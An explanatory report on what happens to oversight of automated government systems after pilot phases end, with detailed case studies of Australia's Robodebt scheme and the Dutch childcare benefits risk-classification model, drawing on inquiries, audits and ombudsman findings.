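# What happens to monitoring of automated systems after pilot-phase oversight ends

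## What changes when a pilot ends

Public bodies use automated systems for tasks such as checking benefit claims, forecasting crime and reading medical scans. Some systems apply fixed rules that officials wrote, while others use machine learning to derive rules from past cases. An agency often tries a system in one district or on a few thousand cases, with researchers, managers and frontline staff watching the results, before using it everywhere. The usual account is that this attention fades once the system becomes routine, and that errors go unnoticed until the people they hurt complain loudly enough.

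This account fits only some cases. Some well-known failures never had a proper trial, and in others auditors or inspectors did check later but reached the wrong conclusions. Telling these cases apart requires careful definitions, because officials use "pilot", "evaluation", "audit" and "monitoring" loosely.

### What the words mean

A pilot is a trial of a system, limited in cases, places or time, that is meant to inform a decision about wider use. Roll-out is the move from a pilot to routine use at full scale. The Australian Treasury describes pilots similarly in *Evaluating pilot programs* (2025) and expects them to end in a decision to scale up, adapt, test further or stop. Jowell (2003) set a stricter standard in *Trying It Out*, a review of British government pilots for the Cabinet Office. Jowell wanted officials to reserve the word "pilot" for rigorous early evaluations of policies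 that ministers could still change, but found departments using it for first phases whose design ministers had already fixed.

Pilot-phase oversight is the extra scrutiny a system gets during a pilot, such as an outside evaluator or a rule that staff check every output by hand. Much of it is evaluation, which means time-limited studies of whether a system works and what effects it has. The *Magenta Book* (HM Treasury, 2026), the British government's guide to evaluation, separates process evaluation (how staff delivered the programme) from impact evaluation (what difference it made) and value-for-money evaluation (whether the benefits justified the cost).

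In an audit, someone who does not run a system examines it against set criteria. INTOSAI, the international organisation of national audit offices, lists three main types in *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019). Financial audits test an agency's accounts, compliance audits test whether it followed the rules that govern it, and performance audits test whether a programme ran economically, efficiently and effectively. The criteria limit what an audit can find. For example, a compliance audit can establish that an agency completed every form the law requires for a model without determining whether the model's answers are right.

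*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, defines monitoring loosely, as any type of measurement, continuous or not. It defines "post-deployment" as the period after an AI system enters "at least partial working operation". Under these definitions, a pilot with real claimants is already post-deployment, so pilot-phase oversight and post-deployment monitoring overlap in time. A one-off evaluation also counts as monitoring.

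To ask whether scrutiny lasts, it is more useful to define post-deployment monitoring narrowly, as repeated measurement of a system and its effects after it has entered real use. Such monitoring can show an agency that a measure has changed, but finding out whether the system caused the change usually takes an impact evaluation. How monitoring relates to auditing is less settled, and NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, lists it among the open questions.

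### What can end at roll-out

Some scrutiny is designed to end with the pilot. An outside evaluator's contract usually ends with a final report, which informs the decision on wider use. Once the agency has decided, it has no immediate reason to pay for more evaluation. The evaluator leaves with a working knowledge of the system's weak points, and the agency loses the one party whose job was to look for problems. Jowell called independence critical and wanted pilots free of any pressure to deliver good results. Resuming the evaluation later is hard. HM Treasury tells evaluators to plan their data collection early, partly because a delivery body may exist only for the life of its programme, and a pilot team that disbands at roll-out poses the same problem.

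The grant often runs out when the pilot ends. The Australian Treasury expects a pilot to need a larger share of its budget for monitoring and evaluation than an ordinary programme does, so some fall at roll-out is normal, but a fall to nothing is dangerous. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) describes two AI tools in a large public education system. One estimates young children's body measurements from photographs, and the other detects early signs of learning difficulty from speech recordings. Its checklist for agencies includes a budget beyond the pilot phase and a plan for retraining the model, because a system can work in a pilot but be impossible to maintain once project support ends. Neither tool had reached broad roll-out, so this is a warning from practitioners, not a measure of how often the problem occurs.

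When a pilot ends, the comparison group usually disappears because everyone now gets the system. During the pilot, evaluators can compare people whose cases went through the system with similar people whose cases did not. The second group is used to estimate what would have happened without the system, which *Test and Learn* (Voisey, Crabolu and colleagues, 2026), an annex to the Treasury guide, calls the counterfactual. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* includes a convenient way to create a comparison group, which is to draw lots to decide who gets access early and who gets it later. That comparison ends when the later group gets access.

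Suppose that benefit overpayments then fall by a tenth. Either the system or a better job market may have caused the fall, and the agency no longer has offices without the system for comparison. Statistical methods can provide part of the answer. For example, if the system acts only on cases above a certain score, evaluators can compare cases just above and just below that score. Other methods compare results before and after the system was introduced, but they need a baseline recorded beforehand.

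In a pilot of a few thousand cases, staff can check every output by hand, including the cases in which the system found nothing wrong. At full scale they generally check only a sample or the cases that the system flags, since the number of reviewers rarely grows as fast as the number of cases. Staff who open only flagged cases still learn about false alarms, but no longer about the problems the system misses. Legara and colleagues also warn that human review (a person checking a system's output before or after it takes effect) can come to exist in name only.

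Pilots have their own reporting as well. The Australian Treasury recommends dashboards, interim reports and regular meetings where managers, frontline staff and evaluators review the figures together. Under arrangements like these, specific people must review the system on set dates. After roll-out, the agency may combine the system's results with its general statistics on speed and cost, where a rise in wrong decisions is hard to see.

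A pilot's small scale is an unplanned safeguard. Ten caseworkers in one office who see the same odd result three times in a week will talk about it, and they probably know whom to contact. If the same error is spread across four hundred offices, each caseworker sees only an occasional strange case. But a pilot can also be too small to reveal rare errors. An error that affects one case in 10,000 has less than a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a pilot of 1,000 cases, yet in a national system with two million cases a year it would affect about 200 people annually. Some faults therefore become visible only after roll-out, when fewer people may be monitoring the system.

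Scrutiny can eventually fall below pilot level, because checking costs money and a system that has run well for years in stable conditions needs less of it than a new one. But official advice in Britain has long been to continue some checks. In 2003 Jowell described the pilot as the first stage of regular, longer-term monitoring, and the UK government now tells evaluators of AI projects to repeat full evaluations after roll-out, at intervals that depend on how much the system and its setting change.

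### Scrutiny that lapsed, never existed or failed

When an automated system does harm for years, people tend to conclude that nobody was watching. That conclusion runs together three quite different histories.

In some cases, an evaluator measured the pilot, but no one measured again after the contract ended. The fairly plain remedy in these cases is to pay for repeated measurement and make a named official accountable for it.

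In other cases there was no pilot-phase oversight to end, because the agency went straight to full scale or ran a "pilot" that taught it nothing. Jowell found much confusion among ministers and civil servants about what counted as a pilot. Some programmes were called pilots although ministers had already fixed every detail, while some real trials were called "pathfinders" or "trailblazers". One minister told the review of having been given a list of such labels to pick from. PIRU, a British policy research unit, summarises the review as finding that, for many pilots, either there was no evaluation or officials made the decision before the evaluators reported. A promise to continue pilot-phase oversight would do nothing for such systems, which have none to continue and often have no baseline either.

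Scrutiny can also lead to the wrong conclusion. An auditor may rely on figures from the agency under audit. An inspector may confirm that staff followed a procedure when the procedure itself was unlawful, and an evaluator may time decisions without checking whether they were correct. INTOSAI accepts that audits can never give absolute assurance. In what it calls an attestation engagement, the responsible body does the measuring and the auditor gathers evidence on the result. More audits on the same terms would do little to correct these failures, because the auditors would need better access or different criteria.

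The boundaries are not always clear. If ministers order a national roll-out six months before the evaluators report, the pilot has an evaluation, but it plays no part in the decision.

### Drift and version change

Even an excellent pilot evaluation goes out of date, through drift or version change. Drift is a change in data, surroundings or use that makes earlier test results a poor guide to current performance. A version change replaces or alters the model itself, so the old evaluation describes a system no longer in use.

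In an invented example, a welfare agency builds a model that scores housing-benefit claims for the risk of overpayment and sends the riskiest 5 per cent to an officer. In the pilot, the model scores 2,000 claims and flags 100. Officers check all 2,000 by hand and find overpayments in 60 of the 100 claims the model flagged and in 40 of the 1,900 it did not flag. The agency is satisfied and rolls the model out nationally. After that, officers check only the flagged claims.

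Over the next two years, many claimants take up delivery work through apps, and their pay begins to swing from month to month. The agency trained the model on people with steady wages, so the model scores these swings as a sign of undeclared income. Now only 30 of every 100 flagged claims contain an overpayment, and the other 70 claimants face a needless investigation. The software has not changed. It still runs without a fault and flags exactly 5 per cent of claims, as the agency set it up to do. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 sources, calls a failure silent when the system stays up and returns technically valid answers while their quality falls. An agency that tallied its officers' findings every month would notice the rise in false alarms, but not the overpayments that the model now misses, because no officer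 opens those files.

In the third year the supplier installs a new version that also reads bank transactions. The figure of 60 in 100 stays in the agency's documents, and perhaps in its answers to parliament, but it describes a model the agency has switched off. The new version may well be better, but nobody has measured it. A version change is easier to catch than drift because it happens on a known date. The agency can demand a fresh test before the switch, and the UK government asks evaluators to state which AI model they studied. Drift can happen at any time, so noticing it takes repeated measurement.

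That measurement depends on basics such as dated copies of the data. *From Pre-labeling to Production* (2025), an account of a public-sector machine-learning project, describes teams that had trouble detecting drift because they could not receive new versions of the data and worked from fixed copies instead. There is also little evidence that the available monitoring methods work. Of the 78 sources in the review by Naveed and colleagues that present a method or tool, 45 contain no formal evaluation of it, 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and 9 report a test in live use.

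### Four questions for each case

A debt-recovery scheme and a driverless car have little in common, but the same four questions make their histories comparable:

1. Was there a pilot, and who examined it?
2. What scrutiny ended or shrank at roll-out?
3. What remained?
4. Who found the failure, and after how long?

The oversight that remains after a pilot may include human review or routine inspection, which checks cases on a schedule or at random, regardless of complaints. Very often it is complaint-driven, which means it begins when affected people, courts or the press raise an alarm. Complaint-driven oversight usually survives roll-out because it costs the agency nothing. It works badly for people who don't know that a system judged their case, and Rao and colleagues cite research suggesting that people may stay silent when reporting is too burdensome or when they don't know they can report.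 The time taken to discover a fault is a rough test of the remaining oversight, which worked if the agency's own monitoring found the fault within weeks but not if a court found it after several years.

Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions. A public inquiry with legal powers can use documents and testimony to reconstruct who knew what, and when, in a single case. A field trial can measure a system's effect against a comparison group, but only for the place and months of the trial. Audits and inspections establish whether an agency met set criteria at the time of the visit, and an audit across many agencies can also establish how common monitoring is. Sector records, such as registers of accidents or recalls, cover far more systems but contain only what somebody reported. Experiments on human reviewers can isolate causes, but volunteers judging invented cases may not behave like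 officials with a backlog. Theory can provide a reason to expect scrutiny to fade, but finding out how often it does requires measurement.

Inquiries need the most caution as evidence because governments hold them mostly into failures. Weak oversight and serious harm will often appear together in inquiry reports, but these reports leave out systems that kept working after oversight lapsed and those where monitoring caught a fault early and the matter ended without publicity. Incident databases have a similar bias. A participant in one of the workshops that Rao and colleagues drew on complained that the incidents people track depend heavily on news coverage. An inquiry can show how a lapse led to harm in one case. Estimating how many lapses lead to harm would require a survey of many systems at once, or a set of cases that someone chose before knowing how they turned out.

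## What public inquiries found about Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government demanded that hundreds of thousands of people repay welfare benefits, often based on an estimate of their earnings. The press called the scheme Robodebt. The Department of Human Services ran the scheme by comparing the income people had reported while on benefits with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures differed, the department asked the person to explain, and it raised a debt if they did not. The Department of Social Services was responsible for benefits law and policy. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, took evidence on how the scheme began and why it lasted so long.

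### How averaging produced a debt

Australian law bases a person's benefit on what they earn in each fortnight. The tax office data gave only a total, either for the year or for the employment period the employer had entered. To get fortnightly figures, the department divided the total evenly across the period, a method known as income averaging.

Suppose a worker earns A$26,000 over 13 fortnights, loses the job, and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit, correctly reporting no income. If the employer's record covers the whole year, averaging turns the A$26,000 into A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights, so the worker seems to have failed to report A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefit. To keep the sums simple, assume a benefit of A$500 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. The apparent overpayment is then A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in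 all. The 10 per cent penalty that the department often added brings the demand to A$6,435, although the worker owes nothing.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. It would also have worked in this example if the employer had entered the exact dates of the job, because the A$26,000 would then have been averaged over the 13 fortnights worked, at A$2,000 each. But employers did not have to give dates more precise than the financial year. Many people on benefits have irregular work, and an expert who reported to the Royal Commission pointed out on Austaxpolicy that students are especially exposed to averaging errors because the academic and tax years do not coincide.

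The department had evidence that income averaging was inaccurate before it held any pilot. In 2014 it tested the method by comparing debts calculated by averaging with the amounts its officers had worked out by hand, and just over 95 per cent of them differed. That figure comes from a summary of the Royal Commission's findings that the Attorney-General's Department wrote for senior officials and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet later released. It does not show how large the differences were or how many were in the recipient's favour.

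### A pilot that followed the decision

Officials drafted the policy before they had settled the process. Tenille Collins, who worked on the proposal, told the Royal Commission that on 8 December 2014 her team was still revising the process it meant to test, and that a draft policy proposal existed two days later. She called this "highly unusual", according to The New Daily's *Robodebt rushed, royal commission hears* (2023). A cabinet committee approved the scheme on 25 March 2015, to start on 1 July. The pilot took place between those dates, beginning in April or May.

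The Robodebt pilot had two phases, the first with 1,000 benefit recipients and the second with 1,600. It was meant to test how well a manual version of the process worked while programmers built the online system. About 60 per cent of the people in the pilot did not respond when the department tried to reach them, a far higher share than the budget estimates had assumed. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet summary, officials did not check the pilot's debts against payslips. They also did not use the pilot to settle whether income averaging was lawful.

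Even so, the response rate should have worried officials, because the department averaged people's income when they did not reply. In Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the inquiry calls the result "alarming" and says that, at full scale, 60 per cent of the planned cases could be expected to end in debts that were probably inaccurate. Some officials took silence as consent. The Canberra Times' *Robodebt rolled out despite pilot problems* quotes a May 2015 email in which Jason Ryman, a director in the compliance branch, supposed that people who did not make contact were satisfied with the information in the letter. Ryman accepted at the hearing that some of them might never have received the letter.

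Staff drafted a brief on the results for the department's Secretary, Kathryn Campbell, but an email of 25 November 2015 recorded that it was "not progressing to the Secretary". The Royal Commission thought that Campbell either had heard the results orally, preferring not to have them in writing, or had not heard them because her staff feared delivering bad news. When the email was sent, the full manual programme had been running for almost five months. The Robodebt "pilot" was the kind Jowell had complained of in Britain, the first phase of a policy that ministers had already fixed.

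### From 20,000 files a year to 20,000 letters a week

The scheme changed its name and its methods several times, but averaging continued throughout.

| Began | Version | How it worked |
|---|---|---|
| April or May 2015 | Pilot | Officers handled cases by hand, relying on tax data where people did not reply |
| July 2015 | Manual programme | The same approach, with far more averaging than before |
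| July 2016 | Online Compliance Intervention | Recipients entered their past pay on a website, and software calculated the debt |
| February 2017 | Employment Income Confirmation | Staff had to take a manual step before the department used an average |
| October 2018 | Check and Update Past Income | A new online platform, with averaging until November 2019 |

The Online Compliance Intervention began as a limited release, the last part of which involved about 1,000 people. In September 2016 the department moved to 20,000 letters a week. According to the inquiry's overview of this period, reprinted in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), "no proper evaluation" of the pilot or the manual programme had taken place by then. The department had also put off testing the screens on users until 2017. The software sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and sometimes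 counted the same earnings twice because it failed to match two versions of an employer's name.

The department had matched its records against tax data since 1991, but had enough staff to investigate only about 20,000 discrepancies a year. Under Robodebt, it sent that many letters in a week and expected to complete 783,000 assessments in 2016–17, roughly 39 times the old number. These figures come from *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (Meers, Durvasula and colleagues, 2017), a paper by staff of the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about federal agencies.

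The new cases also differed from the ones officers had previously chosen to review, which had the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. The Royal Commission concluded that those earlier files had probably already yielded most of the money owed for the years in question. In its savings forecast, the department still treated the hundreds of thousands of remaining discrepancies as debts to collect, even though its results from the earlier files were a poor guide to what it would find in the rest.

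According to Meers and colleagues, an officer had to establish the facts under the old procedure. The officer asked the person for payslips and, if these did not settle the matter, generally used legal powers to get fortnightly payroll records from the employer. Departmental guidelines allowed averaging only after the officer had tried every means of finding the real figures. The online system shifted almost all of this work to the recipient, and if the recipient did not supply the figures in time, the software used the average. The department no longer asked employers for the records, which made the scheme cheap enough to run at such a scale.

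Many recipients could not do the work. The letters concerned earnings from up to five or six years earlier, although the department's website had advised people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed, and some former recipients had moved house or stopped checking their government accounts. The department left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Replying did not always help. Some people logged on and correctly confirmed their employer's name and annual total, and the department then averaged that total. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging, according to department figures reprinted by barnoldlaw.

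The officers' enquiries had also served as human review, because an officer who obtained real payroll records would see at once if the data match was wrong. In January 2017, a whistleblower inside the department alleged that staff could not check the automated results against evidence people had sent in earlier, according to extracts on Self Employed Australia's site.

The department could learn little about accuracy from what it did measure. It announced that about 80 per cent of the letters it sent between July and December 2016 had ended in a debt, and critics replied that this meant an error rate of 20 per cent. Both sides relied on a figure that counted every debt based on averaged income as real, so a system that raised a false debt against everyone who failed to reply would score very well. Under the second online version, which had the extra manual step, about 48 per cent of people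 who received a first letter turned out to have no debt. The department still used averages in roughly half to two-thirds of the debts it calculated in the scheme's last three financial years.

### Warnings inside the two departments

Lawyers at Social Services had found the central flaw before the scheme existed. In late 2014 they advised that a debt calculated by spreading annual income evenly might not be consistent with the legislation. A colleague repeated the objection in January 2015, and on 20 February Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, signed a minute stating that the law would have to change.

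Later documents omitted the advice. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet summary, officials at Human Services dealt with the objection by removing the references to averaging. The proposal that reached the cabinet committee in March did not mention averaging and included an assurance to ministers that the department would not change how it assessed income or calculated overpayments. Ministers who did not know the proposal's history therefore had no reason to ask for legal advice on averaging. The Royal Commission later recommended that any legal advice on a proposal accompany it when it circulates to cabinet.

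Frontline staff raised concerns next. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her managers in early 2016 that the process could not gather the information needed to calculate a debt properly. She wrote to Campbell directly in January 2017, and the Royal Commission found that Campbell failed to engage with her concerns. Briefings to the minister during 2016 had omitted such concerns and reported record numbers of reviews and large savings.

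That same January, while the scheme was receiving heavy news coverage, an acting head of the department asked for legal advice on averaging. By then, Human Services had been using the method at scale for 18 months without any internal or external legal advice on it. The Royal Commission found that Campbell told officials to stop answering the request because she was concerned that the Ombudsman might learn the scheme was unlawful. The government's Office of Legal Services Coordination also asked whether there was a significant legal issue to report. It dropped the matter after a conversation with the department's chief counsel that nobody recorded in writing.

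Social Services got a second warning in August 2018, when the law firm Clayton Utz advised in a draft that the department could not determine a person's entitlement by averaging their income. Officials paid the invoice but never asked the firm to finalise the advice, and the minister did not see it. The scheme continued for more than a year after the draft advice.

### The Ombudsman's investigation

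Complaints to the Ombudsman rose sharply at the end of 2016. In January 2017 the office opened an investigation, which was probably the best chance anyone had to stop Robodebt. Its scope included whether the scheme complied with the law.

Officials from Social Services met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January and did not mention the 2014 advice. They then obtained a new opinion from one of their own lawyers, which accepted averaging as a "last resort". When the Ombudsman's office asked for the scheme's legal basis in February, the department sent the new opinion and withheld the old one. But Human Services had separately given the investigators the minute Morrison had signed, which referred to legislation, so the investigators asked again. On 1 March Social Services sent both opinions and said that Human Services had changed the process in response to the earlier concerns. The Royal Commission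 found this false. The supposed change, allowing recipients to correct the tax data, had been part of the proposal from the start.

The investigators had the 2014 advice a month before they reported, but they left out the question of legal authority. In *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017), acting Ombudsman Richard Glenn accepted that the rules built into the software reflected the law. The report's eight recommendations concerned usability, transparency and fairness. In the accompanying release, *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink's automated debt system* (Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2017), Glenn said that better planning, system testing and risk management could have reduced many of the problems.

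Deception explains only part of this outcome. The paper by Meers and colleagues shows that when the office called the debts accurate, it meant they were "accurate decisions, based on the information which is available to DHS", that is, on the tax data. By this standard the A$5,850 debt in the example above is accurate, because the software divided A$26,000 by 26 correctly. The same paper notes that the law uses fortnightly income and that averaging could make a debt too high or too low. Meers and colleagues therefore understood the flaw, but they tested accuracy by whether the calculation followed from the data, and the data were the problem. If officials had been franker, the legal conclusion might have changed, but the test of accuracy would not have.

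The report protected the scheme for two more years. Ministers and officials cited it to journalists, opposition politicians, academics and a Senate committee that had made its own adverse findings. The department had also made some improvements during the investigation. In February 2017 it redesigned the website with the government's digital agency and tested it on users. This made the website easier to use but did not help people who never received the letter.

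The Ombudsman's office followed up in late 2018 on whether the department had carried out its recommendations. This time the draft report had a section on legality. Renée Leon, who had succeeded Campbell at Human Services, wrote to the Ombudsman, Michael Manthorpe, on 8 March 2019 that the legal position was "not uncertain", and five days later Manthorpe agreed to remove the section. On 27 March Leon received draft advice from government lawyers that contradicted her letter, but she did not correct what she had told him. In April the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) announced that the departments had made "significant progress" on its 2017 recommendations.

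The Royal Commission recommended that department heads have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman with investigations. That duty would deal with withheld documents, but it would not stop an investigator from using the wrong test of accuracy.

### The unfinished review and the unpublished rulings

Human Services hired the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in February 2017 to help with the scheme's operational problems. PwC's staff worked until early June, understood that they were to deliver a report, and had nearly finished one that was critical of the scheme. The Royal Commission concluded that Campbell decided the department should not receive it, because its detail on the scheme's deficiencies would damage the department's reputation and her own. PwC had the access that auditors often lack, but it worked for the department it was reviewing, and the department could decide whether PwC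 delivered a report.

People could also appeal their debts to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reconsidered government decisions, and several tribunal members set debts aside. On 8 March 2017, a month before the Ombudsman reported, tribunal member Terry Carney, a law professor, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment. He directed the department to recalculate the debt from fortnightly salary records.

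Human Services followed Carney's ruling in that case but kept averaging income in the others. It did not appeal, although its agreement with Social Services called for the two departments to consider appealing decisions that raised an important point of law. An appeal would have taken the dispute to a higher level of the tribunal and made it public. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients could not cite the ruling, and Human Services did not tell other tribunal members about it. Neither department had a system for noticing that several members had reached the same conclusion.

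The tribunal therefore worked as designed for each person who reached it, but it could not stop a practice. To reach it, people needed some understanding of how their debt had arisen, and the department's letters did not explain this. Carney set out the legal objections in an academic article in April 2018. That article and a further tribunal ruling led Social Services to seek the Clayton Utz advice.

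### How the scheme ended

Two recipients finally forced the government to address whether the debts were lawful by suing in the Federal Court. Madeleine Masterton filed her case in February 2019. Within days the department recalculated her debt, and it later reduced it to nothing in the hope of ending the case without a ruling. But the case made government lawyers examine the law, and the draft advice that reached Leon on 27 March was that averaging could not establish Masterton's debt. It also recommended that the department consult the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, before deciding what to do about the whole scheme.

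The department took five months to prepare that request. The Solicitor-General advised on 24 September that averaged data could not prove a debt without further evidence of steady income. Stuart Robert, the minister then in charge, did not learn of the opinion until 29 October, and Social Services received it on 7 November. On 19 November Robert announced that the government would stop raising debts solely from averages. Soon afterwards the government settled the second case, brought by Deanna Amato, and the court declared that averaged income could not establish her debt.

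In 2020 the government agreed to refund every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of just under A$2,000 each, and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. It settled a class action that November, on the day the trial was due to start. After the Royal Commission's evidence became public, members of the class action reopened the settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay them a further A$475 million, subject to the court's approval.

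The scheme also failed in its aim of saving money. The government had budgeted for A$4.772 billion in savings. The Royal Commission put the actual savings at about A$406 million and the cost of running the scheme and winding it back at about A$971 million, for a net loss of A$565 million before the 2025 settlement.

### The corruption findings of 2026

In a sealed chapter of its report, the Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, a federal investigative body. *Operation Myrtleford*, which the National Anti-Corruption Commission published in March 2026, contains findings on all six.

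Two of the six people investigated engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled officers of Social Services in 2015 while the two departments were preparing the cabinet submission. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the 2017 investigation. The other four did not engage in corrupt conduct as the law defines it: Kathryn Campbell, Scott Morrison, Annette Musolino (chief counsel at Human Services) and Catherine Halbert (a senior official at Social Services).

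The investigators did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution. They judged there was not enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, partly because criminal courts cannot use key admissions made to the anti-corruption body. They made no recommendations, saying the government had already carried out the Royal Commission's recommendations on the budget process and on dealing with the Ombudsman.

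These findings are narrower than the Royal Commission's. Holmes had concluded that Withnell set out to mislead cabinet itself and that Halbert took part in misleading the Ombudsman. The National Anti-Corruption Commission had to answer a different question, whether each person's conduct met a statutory definition of corruption. Its decision on the four does not mean the checks they dealt with had worked. But two separate inquiries have now found that an official deliberately misled the Ombudsman, so deliberate deception is the best-supported explanation of any single failure in the scheme's history.

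### An unevaluated pilot and failed checks

Robodebt's pilot was never properly evaluated, so the scheme does not fit the usual pattern in which good oversight of a pilot fades after roll-out. The pilot came after the decision to go ahead, it did not test the accuracy or legality of the debts, and its one useful result never went to the head of the department in writing. As the scheme grew, it lost a check that predated the pilot, in which an officer looked for real payroll records before raising a debt.

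The scheme lasted because later scrutiny, though plentiful, failed to stop it. Recipients, journalists and welfare groups had identified the fault within about four months of the full release in September 2016, which is quick for complaint-driven oversight, but averaging continued for almost three more years. The time it takes to discover a fault is therefore an incomplete test of oversight, since the longer delay here was between discovery and action. More frequent monitoring would have added to evidence the department already had. The people who held that evidence could withhold it from the Ombudsman, decline to receive it from PwC or confine it to a single tribunal case, until litigation required the government's lawyers to say whether the debts were lawful.

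## What inquiries found about the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

During the 2010s the Dutch tax administration wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered many of them to repay large sums in childcare benefit. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. As with Robodebt, debt collection was harsh and many bodies looked into the problem without stopping it. But Robodebt's software calculated debts, while the Dutch risk classification model picked out applications for an official to examine, and the official then decided what the parent would lose. This makes it harder to separate the harm caused by the model from the harm caused by the law, fraud investigators and the courts.

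### How a small error became a large debt

Childcare benefit covers part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) puts the share at up to 96 per cent for low-income households and a third for high-income households. Toeslagen, the benefits branch of the tax administration, pays in advance and calculates the final amount after the year ends. Parents whose income or childcare hours turn out differently than expected may have to repay some of the money.

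Until October 2019, officials could treat a parent's whole claim as invalid if the parent had not supplied some piece of information or had left a small part of their own contribution unpaid. The finance ministry acknowledged this in *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021), a letter to parliament of 8 December.

Suppose a family's childcare costs €12,000 a year and the benefit covers 90 per cent of it, or €10,800. The parents owe the other €1,200 but pay only €1,000. A proportionate correction would reclaim €180, reducing the benefit to 90 per cent of the €11,800 actually paid. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the office could demand back the full €10,800.

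The rule cost poor families the most, because they received the most benefit. The office also barred many of them from repaying in instalments. According to Amnesty International, if the office had labelled a parent a fraudster and the debt exceeded €3,000, it recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence" without checking, which ruled out a payment plan.

The government made fighting benefit fraud a priority from 2011. Pressure grew with the "Bulgarian fraud", in which a criminal group registered people from Bulgaria at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. Amnesty International, drawing on a parliamentary inquiry, says the tax administration had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to pay for its new detection methods. Officials therefore had a reason to reclaim money whether or not the accusations were right.

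### How the model chose cases

Staff at the benefits office built the model in 2013 and ran it every month from April 2013 until November 2019, separately for childcare benefit and housing benefit. The office formally retired it in July 2020. The ministry explained how the model worked in an earlier *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021), sent on 26 November 2021 after a member of parliament demanded the model's release.

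Staff trained the model on thousands of past applications that officials had checked by hand and found correct or incorrect. Some of the first examples came from a register of suspected fraud. Later, staff added cases the model had selected and others they had drawn at random.

Staff also proposed the indicators, of which there were several dozen, and kept those that helped separate correct applications from incorrect ones. The indicators included household income, the number of children, the distance between home and childcare, existing benefit debts, whether the applicant had a partner and whether they were a Dutch citizen. The tax administration told Dutch journalists that a low income raised the score and a high income lowered it, according to NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service*. The model counted anyone with a Dutch passport as Dutch, so press reports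 that it penalised dual nationals were wrong.

Each time staff retrained the model on new examples, they created a new version whose weights and thresholds could differ from the previous one's. The indicators also affected one another. The ministry says it therefore cannot state how much any single indicator added to a score over the years.

Each month the model scored every draft award between 0 and 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90 per cent of applications scored below 0.2. Officials started with the highest scores and went as far down the list as staffing allowed, skipping applications that had not changed or that they had recently checked. Between 2014 and 2019, the model sent about 370 childcare cases a month to manual review. These cases involved roughly 20,000 people in total, about the same as the number of letters Robodebt sent in a week.

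The reviewing officials knew neither the score nor the reason for the selection, so the score could not bias them, but they also did not know what to look for. Some asked parents for a few documents, others for complete records over a long period. Meanwhile, new applicants waited a month, or sometimes several, for any money. Existing recipients kept their old amount but did not get the increase they had requested.

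These reviews then became training data, which probably built the office's mistakes into the model. Officials could reject a whole claim over a small unpaid contribution. The ministry admits that officials also wrongly cut benefits when parents sent no documents or when the office failed to record them properly. A model trained on such decisions would flag parents who had broken a minor rule or not answered a letter, as well as those who had claimed too much.

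*Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* gives the benefits office's own figures for 2014 to 2019. Parents sent no evidence in reply to 43 per cent of the letters about childcare benefit. The office stopped the benefit in 10,181 cases, and in about two-thirds of these it had sent one letter and no reminder.

### No pilot, and no check on who was selected

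The ministry describes no pilot of the model. In 2013, staff tested whether the indicators had predictive value and put the useful ones straight into operation. The ministry mentions no outside evaluator from that period, no comparison group and no test of how the model would affect different kinds of applicant, so in the benefits scandal this scrutiny was missing from the start rather than dropped later.

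Records of the model's early years are incomplete. The government has published more than seventy documents about the model, mostly working instructions and descriptions of data sources. Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief over openbaarmaking risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* (2021) lists them, including a 30-page description of risk selection from March 2014. But staff had not kept most of the papers in a central archive, and the ministry cannot promise that the set is complete. The Dutch data protection authority found no documentation of the model's training before March 2016, so it could not establish for itself which indicators the office had used in the first three years.

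Staff did monitor the model once it was running. They evaluated its technical performance, how officials handled the cases and the money it brought in. They also detected drift. As non-Dutch applicants submitted more correct applications, citizenship stopped helping to predict errors. Staff therefore removed it from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the housing model after April 2019, without anyone at the office having decided that it was discriminatory.

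In 2018, staff began to examine who the model selected, but the Ministerie van Financiën says they did so properly only in late 2019, when an outside advisory committee on benefits asked for the figures. Among the 1,000 highest childcare scores from one month of 2019, staff found that people without Dutch nationality, single parents, city dwellers and households with incomes under €20,000 were over-represented. The childcare model no longer contained the citizenship indicator by then, so the remaining indicators must have been enough to put many non-Dutch parents near the top of the list.

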